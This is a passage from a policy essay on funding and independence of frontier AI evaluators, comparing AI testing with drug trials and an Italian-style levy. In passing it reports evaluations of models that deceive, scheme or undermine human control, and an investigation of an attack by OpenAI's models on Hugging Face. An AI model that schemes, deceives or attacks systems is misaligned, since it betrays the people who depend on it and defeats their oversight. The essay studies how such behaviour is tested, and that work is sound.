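This result is less reassuring than it looks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They later added an analysis pooling all five tasks, which suggests that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). The trial therefore makes a very large effect unlikely but does not rule out a moderate one.

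The result is also out of date. The last session was in August 2025, and developers had released newer models by the time the results appeared in February 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

### Who funded the biology trial?

The money for the trial came from the Frontier Model Forum, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, and Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics. The Forum is an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the makers of every model in the trial helped to pay for it through the Forum. Employees of those four companies, and of Meta and Amazon, also helped with the study's design and operations.

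However, the funders did not have the control that a drug company has over a trial it sponsors. Hong and colleagues consulted them on parts of the design but gave them no authority over it. An independent statistician assigned the participants to groups, and the people who judged the results did not know who had used AI. Hong and colleagues registered their analysis plan before they learned who was in which group, and have published their code.

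The funders were more involved in the decision to publish. An advisory board of ten experts had to authorise publication, and the Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on it. Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* announced in June 2025 that the board's review would determine whether and when the results came out. A good reason for such a review is that some findings could help people who want to make a biological weapon. But the board could also use this power to delay a result that embarrassed the developers.

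The result suited the developers, but nothing suggests that they biased it. The trial's main weakness was that hardly anyone finished the tasks, which outsiders had not expected either. In a separate survey, subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would succeed.

### Developers mark their own work

Developers pay for and run many of the tests themselves. OpenAI's "Preparedness Framework" sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A model reaches the highest cyber level, "Critical", if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI defines the threshold, tests the model and decides whether it has been crossed.

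Before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that its preliminary tests could not rule out the Critical level and that it had increased its work on safeguards. AISI's later results on Zero Energy make that caution look justified. But an outside check matters most when a developer wrongly declares a model safe, and it works only if the outsiders can test the same model.

OpenAI has let outside organisations test early versions of its models since GPT-4. They examined GPT-5's ability to hack, plan laboratory work and act alone for long periods, as well as its tendency to deceive. OpenAI describes these tests as a supplement to its own, and it decides which organisations to invite.

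### Who pays the outsiders?

The British government set up AISI in 2023 as part of its science and technology department. AISI says it had studied more than 30 advanced AI systems by late 2025. Although it doesn't need developers' money, it does need their cooperation. For example, only OpenAI can supply a version of Astra with the safeguards switched off.

METR, a non-profit evaluator, took no payment from Anthropic for an assessment it published in November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did give it free tokens, the units in which developers charge for using a model. Transluce, another non-profit, has a similar arrangement with OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that neither the organisation nor its staff will accept payment, but that OpenAI will cover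 computing costs and provide devices and desks.

An evaluator that refuses developers' money can still have ties to them that raise doubts about its independence. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that others have attacked some evaluators for their links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. These concerns are fair, but the field is small, and a rule as strict as the accountants' would probably exclude many of the people who know how to test these models.

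Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly. Accenture will test the safeguards of Anthropic's newest models, try to make the models misbehave, and assess their alignment, or whether they pursue the aims their developers intended. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

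That is in tension with Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which lists financial independence from the developer among an evaluator's needs. Accenture has many other clients and could survive losing this one, but it would have two business relationships to protect. Anthropic says the money should come from governments or a pooled fund, and that it is paying Accenture directly because neither source exists yet.

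### A voluntary fund that is running down

The closest thing to a pooled fund is the AI Safety Fund, which started in October 2023 with a little over $10 million. According to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the money came from the Forum's four founding companies, the Packard Foundation, two other philanthropic organisations and the investor Jaan Tallinn. Italy's drug levy raised more than four times as much in 2025 alone.

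In the second of its two rounds of grants, the fund gave more than $5 million to 11 organisations, an average of more than $450,000 each, chosen from over 100 proposals, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The recipients included Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers and is now assessing OpenAI's models, and SecureBio, which Anthropic uses as an evaluator. Both have therefore received money that came partly from companies whose models they examine, although it reached them through a pooled fund.

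Small grants can produce useful tests. The fund helped SecureBio develop a test of 322 questions about practical problems in virus research. Regulators and academics can now use it too. Hong and colleagues used scores on the test to help choose the models for their trial. Their results also show the test's limits, because models that do very well on written questions were not much help to novices in the lab.

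An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, originally ran the fund. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum, the companies' own association, has managed the fund directly since then. The remaining money will go to narrowly defined research projects. The Forum has announced no plan to add more, and no company has to contribute.

### What evaluators may see and publish

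In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise. Both companies also signed up to a White House accord under which developers work with independent auditors or evaluators. The arrangements that followed differ considerably.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it was giving the evaluator METR "employee-like" access. Six METR staff have company equipment, desks and the use of internal tools, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR will publish its risk assessments and that Anthropic cannot veto the conclusions. Anthropic can, however, require METR to remove certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's other evaluators get less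 access and narrower rights to publish.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors, each with an agreed scope: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they can publish independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Transluce has set out its terms in the most detail. For six weeks from early December, its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They can also review some of OpenAI's internal tests for deception and manipulation. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

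Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can ask Transluce to remove non-public information. Transluce may not publish any results about unreleased models. The board's safety committee will get the full version.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine human control. The access rules limit what the team can see, but OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo explain those limits publicly.

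Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. AI safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of OpenAI's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agrees but is glad that the programme exists, since nobody was forcing OpenAI to do it (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

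Much of this work concerns alignment rather than dangerous capabilities, but evaluators who want to test a model's knowledge of weapons have to negotiate with the same companies over the same things.

### Money, access and permission to publish

An evaluator can depend on a developer for money, access to the model or permission to publish, and avoiding one of these doesn't remove the others.

| Work | Who pays | Who controls access | Who can limit publication |
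|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own tests | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, more than for METR |
| METR at Anthropic | Not Anthropic, apart from free tokens | Anthropic | Anthropic, by redaction |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Not OpenAI, apart from computing and equipment | OpenAI | OpenAI, by redaction and a ban on results about unreleased models |
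| The novice biology trial | The Frontier Model Forum and two other funders | The three developers, for models without safety filters | An advisory board on which two funders had seats |

Dependence on money is the most familiar from drug trials. METR and Transluce have largely avoided it, but Accenture has not.

Independent researchers have a harder time getting the access they need to test AI models than to test drugs. Once a drug is on sale, they can buy it and test it for whatever they like, as Italian researchers did with old cancer drugs. Anyone can also pay to use an AI model, but only after the developer releases it and only with its safeguards on. Open-weight models are the exception, because outsiders can download them and run them themselves.

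An unpaid evaluator may therefore still want to stay on good terms with the developer. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a larger assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Transluce will probably be negotiating access for that assessment while it writes up the pilot. A month before Anthropic published its terms, Gyges similarly argued that Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave METR.

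Some limits on publication are necessary. A full account of how a model broke into a well-protected network would help criminals, and developers have trade secrets to protect. But OpenAI's ban on publishing results about unreleased models, which are the models the public knows least about, covers harmless findings as well as dangerous ones.

The right to describe such limits improves on what often happens with drugs, where doctors may not know that an unpublished trial took place. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It will record its working conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

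METR's work shows how much the effect of redaction can vary. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for an assessment published in November. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data to find out how fast the models were improving. METR estimated that the rate was about twice what it had been earlier, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers cannot check whether the evidence supports the estimate.

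## Would a levy like Italy's work for AI testing?

A levy could easily raise enough money to test AI models. What it would achieve depends on when the tests take place. Italy's experience is a good guide to studies of models already in use, but a poor guide to tests done before release.

### Which drug scheme is the right comparison?

Italy's fund mostly pays for studies of drugs that doctors already prescribe, on questions that companies have little reason to answer. Released AI models raise similar questions. For example, the trial by Hong and colleagues left open whether AI gives novices moderate help in the laboratory. Governments would benefit from a larger trial with newer models, but no single developer would gain much. Developers also have little reason to study what someone could do by combining their model with a rival's, or by removing the safeguards from an open-weight model.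 Answers that come after a model's release still have some value, because they can affect how developers protect later models.

A test before release helps the developer decide whether to release the model as it is, add safeguards or wait. A result that arrives a month late is much less useful, and if the developer has already published the model's weights, nobody can take them back. Such a test resembles a pivotal drug trial, so the closest drug schemes are the untried American plans for public bodies to run those trials.

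AI models also change much faster than drugs. Haloperidol is the same molecule that doctors prescribed decades ago, so an old trial of it can still guide treatment. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that a finding about an AI model should apply only to the version tested. An AI fund would therefore get more lasting value from reusable test methods than from any single result.

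### Drug regulation as a model for AI

Writers who compare AI with drugs have mostly asked whether developers should need permission to release a model, and less often who should run the tests.

One reason to make companies get permission before they sell a product is that it produces evidence. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites Amy Kapczynski's argument that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. Companies also take a regulator more seriously when it can keep a product off the market than when it can only fine them, since a rich AI company can treat a fine as an ordinary expense.

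*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a detailed scheme based mainly on US aircraft certification and partly on drug approval. A developer would need the regulator's permission to start training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model met each one. The developer could release the model only after the regulator had checked the results.

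*Certified Safe* counts the small number of powerful models as an advantage, because a regulator could examine each one closely. Writing the list of requirements would be harder, it says, citing *An FDA for AI?* (Carson Ezell and Daniel Carpenter, 2024). A drug regulator knows which disease a drug should treat and can ask for a trial in patients who have it. A general-purpose AI model has no single use, and a regulator cannot demand a test for a danger nobody has thought of. Independent research on released models could help discover what belongs on the list.

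Under this scheme, developers would still run the experiments. Angell and Rodwin criticised the same arrangement in drug regulation, and *Certified Safe* itself warns that a company might falsify its data. A fund that chose and paid the testers would reduce that risk, whether or not a regulator could block the release.

In 2026, the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said that the government was studying an order that would require advanced AI to be "proven safe" before release, and he compared this to the FDA's review of drugs. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) rejects the comparison and predicts that technical decisions would become political. The Cato Institute (2026) expects that a regulator with this power would punish companies the government dislikes.

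Critics also worry that a slow AI regulator could hold back useful products. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* gives the example of propranolol, a heart drug that the FDA approved in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe. The agency did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978, and patients may have died because they could not get it.

These objections are weaker against a levy, because a fund can pay for a test and report the result without giving anyone the power to stop a release. Delay matters only for tests before release, when the developer has to wait for the testers. A wait of a few weeks is far shorter than three years, but it is long for a company that releases a model every couple of months.

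Approval also doesn't guarantee good evidence. The FDA already clears medical devices that use AI. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) found links to registered prospective trials for only 34 of those devices. Researchers had tested only three of the 1,357 on outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions. So independent studies may need another source of money even where a regulator controls access to the market.

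### How would AI testing differ from Italy's trials?

| | Italian drug trials | Research on released AI models | Tests before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Researchers can buy the drug, but not always a matching placebo | Anyone can pay to use the model with its safeguards on | Only the developer can supply the model |
| Time available | Years | Months | Days or weeks |
| Who would pay | Many drug companies | A few developers | The same few developers |
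| Who could do the work | Existing hospitals and universities | Universities and specialist evaluators | A few specialist evaluators and government institutes |
| What they could publish | Full results | Usually full results | A summary, with details going to a public body |

### Getting hold of the model

Paying to use a released model may not be enough to test it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains that outside evaluators also need the developer's permission. In March 2024, more than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for a "safe harbor", or legal protection for people who test models in the public interest. Without it, a developer might cut off a researcher's access for doing the testing that the fund had paid for.

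The model also has to stay available. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that repeating a test requires access to the same version, even after the developer has replaced it. Some Italian trials stopped because researchers could not get a drug or placebo, and an AI developer can withdraw a model much more abruptly.

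Before release, testers can find only what the developer's terms let them look for. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access:

- With black-box access, testers can only give the model tasks and read its output, sometimes including its written reasoning.
- Grey-box access also lets them see some of its internal calculations.
- White-box access lets them see all of those calculations and retrain the model, which may bring out abilities it does not normally show.

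Testers with more limited access are more likely to miss something dangerous. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes "deep, secure access to non-public information" in its definition of an audit.

Developers have some good reasons to be careful with outside testers. Testers could leak trade secrets or take know-how to a rival, and an attacker could use a version without safeguards. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies could manage these problems with measures common in other industries, such as temporary accounts and supervised rooms for reading documents. A levy could pay for such measures, but it could not make an unwilling developer hand over the model.

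### Five new models before a decision

The leading developers each release a new model about every two months on average, according to figures that Kalkar and colleagues cite. AIFA took almost 11 months to rank the proposals in its 2025 call on rare diseases, long enough for a typical developer to release five models. Italian studies then took years to produce results.

Research on released models could cope with some delay if each grant funded a question rather than the study of a particular model. A team could recruit participants and prepare its laboratory, then choose the newest models just before starting. The study would still have to finish within months, or newer models would overtake it, as happened to the trial by Hong and colleagues.

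A yearly call for proposals would be too slow for tests before a model's release. Charnock and colleagues describe testing periods ranging from less than a week to more than 20 working days. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A public fund could not advertise the work, choose a team and sign a contract in that time.

### A few large payers

An AI levy would fall on only a few companies. Six have signed the White House accord on AI safety: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They have agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). But the pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

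A levy on so few companies would be easy to collect, because officials could check each company's accounts thoroughly. But pooling the money would protect testers less than it does in Italy. A drug company that dislikes the result of an Italian trial has usually paid only a small part of the cost. In a fund with six payers, one AI developer might provide a third of the money, and everyone would know it. The developers could also bargain together more easily, and British drug companies have shown how an industry can obtain a programme that suits it.

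Some developers might pay nothing, such as a foreign company that gives away its model's weights and has no sales or staff in the country that charges the levy. Anyone there could still download the model, and the company's competitors would pay to test it. This would be unfair to the competitors, but the tests would be especially useful because nobody can withdraw released weights. They would also be easier to arrange because the fund would not need the developer's cooperation.

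### Who would do the testing?

Italy's grants went to institutions that already had doctors, patients and laboratories. AI has far fewer qualified testers, and Kalkar and colleagues report that many of them come from the same small circle as the developers' staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a regulatory framework proposed by OpenAI, finds that measurement methods, danger thresholds and assessment bodies mostly remain to be built.

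If the levy raised money faster than new testers could be trained, much of it would go to higher pay for existing testers. Some increase may be justified. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that the market may pay expert evaluators less than their work is worth to society. But the fund would need to spend a good deal on training in its early years.

University biologists and computer security researchers could probably do much of the research on released models, but fewer of them would have the security needed to handle an unreleased model without its safeguards.

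### Publishing without helping attackers

AIFA holds back the last payment until the research is published. This rule would suit most research on released models, although the fund should also accept a public report with its data instead of a journal article, because journals are slow. The rule would be dangerous for a test that showed in detail how to use a model to make a weapon, because the testers would have to publish the instructions to collect their last payment.

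Kalkar and colleagues suggest preparing different versions of a report for different readers. The developer and the body that licenses testers would get the full report. The public would get a statement of what the testers examined, the overall result and its limits. Testers could also report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a developer could not pass by withholding information. The fund could make its last payment once the testers had delivered both the full report and the public statement.

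A register would help prevent bad results from going unreported. The fund could record every test before it began and make the entry public when the developer released the model. Researchers registered few of AIFA's early studies, so the fund should require registration before paying anything.

### Is money or access the tighter limit?

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to its securities filing. A levy of 0.1% would have raised

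$17 billion × 0.1% = $17 million.

That amount, from one company in three months, is about the size of one Italian funding call. Four such quarters would raise $68 million, more than the €47.5 million Italy collected from drug companies in 2025. If Anthropic released six models over those four quarters, that would be about $11 million per model.

This would pay for a lot of testing. Grants in the AI Safety Fund's second round averaged a little over $450,000, so $17 million would cover more than 35 grants of that size. Computing can be a large part of the cost. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that one investigation by METR used $400,000 worth of tokens. METR was investigating an attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, an online library of AI models, and OpenAI paid for the tokens. A fund with $17 million could buy the tokens for more than 40 investigations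 of that size without asking the company under investigation to pay.

Developers already seem willing to spend more than such a levy would raise. Anthropic plans to invest an average of at least $200 million a year in its partnership with Accenture alone. A levy would mainly change who decides how to spend the money.

Lack of access limits pre-release testing more than lack of money does. METR and Transluce take no fees from the developers they assess but still depend on them for access. AISI had one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and another $17 million would not have given it a second week.

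Money matters more for research on released models, because researchers can usually start without an invitation from the developer but have to pay for tokens, laboratories and participants. A fund the size of Italy's could make a large difference to this research, at least until there were no more qualified people to support.

### What would have to change?

The fund should keep separate accounts for research on released models and for tests before release. Otherwise the pre-release tests, which are more urgent, would tend to use up all the money. For the research, the fund could follow Italy and Belgium fairly closely, with frequent calls for proposals and grants that let teams switch to a newer model.

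Kalkar and colleagues describe another precedent, the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry fund it jointly. Its research and review committees work independently of the funders and of each other. An AI fund could use the same division, so that the people who chose a study would not also judge its results.

Testing models before release requires standing contracts. The fund could sign agreements lasting several years with a panel of testers, as Baker proposed for drugs, so that a team could start as soon as a model was ready. Kalkar and three colleagues would require AI companies to pay into a fund, whose administrator would choose a tester for each job from competing bids. All four belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so their field would probably gain from such a scheme, but it is still sensible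 to have companies pay for tests without choosing the testers.

Italy's bidding process looks too slow for testing an AI model that is due out in a few weeks. The fund could instead use bids to choose a panel of testers and then assign models to them in rotation. It should also move testers between developers from time to time, so that no tester depends on one company's goodwill.

American drug companies already pay something like a levy for work done before a product's release. AI Now Institute's *The Food and Drug Administration* describes these user fees, which began under a 1992 law and help fund the FDA. Kalkar and colleagues take them as a model. However, the fees pay for officials to review the companies' own trials, so a levy that paid outsiders to test AI models would go considerably further.

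The most important change would be a legal right of access. For example, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that has not become law, would require the largest developers to give a licensed private verifier prompt access to the records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for its assessment. Developers could impose only narrow security rules to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The verifier would have to report any important limits on its access. Kalkar and colleagues would add an arbitrator who could make binding decisions in disputes over access.

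The bill requires a report at least every six months. At the current pace, a developer could release about three models in that time. A law on pre-release testing would have to guarantee testers a minimum period with each important new model, since access on the day before launch would be nearly useless.

European rules are less precise. The code of practice for the EU's AI Act asks developers of models that could pose "systemic risks" to give outside evaluators free access, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). But Charnock and colleagues find that the code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice.

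The levy also needs a base that doesn't shrink as the danger grows. Each of the obvious choices could do so:

| Base | Why receipts could fall while the danger grows |
|---|---|
| Promotional spending | Demand is so strong that developers advertise less |
| Revenue | A developer keeps its strongest model for its own use |
| Development spending | Better methods produce the same abilities for less money |

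The third problem is real. *Certified Safe* gives the example of a model from late 2023 that outperformed the best model of 2021 on a standard test, though it had only one fortieth as many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that companies contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on such AI to a fund that would choose and pay the assessors. A company that spends $19 billion would contribute about $10 million, and one that spends $100 billion would contribute $50 million. The fund's income would grow with the industry's investment, but the proposal relies on companies agreeing to join.

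It might be safer to set the budget first and then divide the cost:

developer's payment = testing budget × (developer's spending on AI development ÷ all covered developers' spending)

If the budget were $100 million and one developer accounted for 30% of development spending, it would pay $30 million. It would still pay $30 million if every developer's spending fell by half. The House bill already defines development spending, but its definition includes security and evaluation, which a levy should exclude to avoid discouraging them. A public body would have to approve the budget, and developers would lobby it for a smaller one, so the law should set a minimum.

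### Would something simpler work?

These sums are small enough that a government could pay for the tests from general taxation. *The Benchmark Ceiling* argues that tests of advanced AI are a public good, like official measurement standards, and deserve public money. Under its proposal, the law would protect the testing institutes from the companies whose models they examined. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* would use industry money for shared testing tools, but not for setting the standards for a safe model.

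The main arguments for a drug levy, fairness and steadier funding, also apply to AI testing. But $68 million a year is a small expense for a large country, so fairness alone is a weak reason to set up a new system. The case for a levy depends mostly on whether the government would keep paying and whether the fund would spend the money more promptly than AIFA has.

Developers could instead pay for each test under strict rules, which is broadly the House bill's approach. The largest developers would hire a licensed verifier themselves, and the bill's registration fee would cover only the cost of registration. The government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the developer had ignored the verifier's warnings. This would give verifiers some reason to be strict.

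They would also want developers to hire them again. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another, and agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages.

Britain's financial regulator avoids part of this problem because it can appoint an outside expert to review a firm and make the firm pay. This would probably work about as well as a levy for AI tests before release, since each test has an obvious company to charge and the largest developers can easily afford it. This system would not normally pay for new test methods, repeats of old studies or research on foreign open-weight models, so pooled money is still best spent on those.

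Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wants companies to fund the staff and computing for a standards body under federal oversight (Claims Journal, 2026). It would resemble FINRA, the industry-funded regulator of American brokerage firms. By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning such a body (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). It could provide a pooled fund sooner than a new tax could. Its independence would depend on who appointed its managers and whether a company could stop paying after a bad result.

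Government institutes could also do the tests alone. They can handle secret information about weapons, and developers may trust them more than a private firm that also works for competitors. But the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues against relying only on CAISI, the American government's testing centre, because nobody yet knows how much testing is enough to call a model safe. It predicts that licensed private verifiers would attract more investment and talent to that problem.

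Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* casts doubt on CAISI's independence from the industry, because CAISI tests models under agreements with their developers. The article also calls for independent researchers to study problems beyond national security, such as privacy. A levy could fund that work and pay outsiders to repeat some of the institutes' less sensitive tests. The institutes would still be the natural place for tests that involve secret information about weapons.
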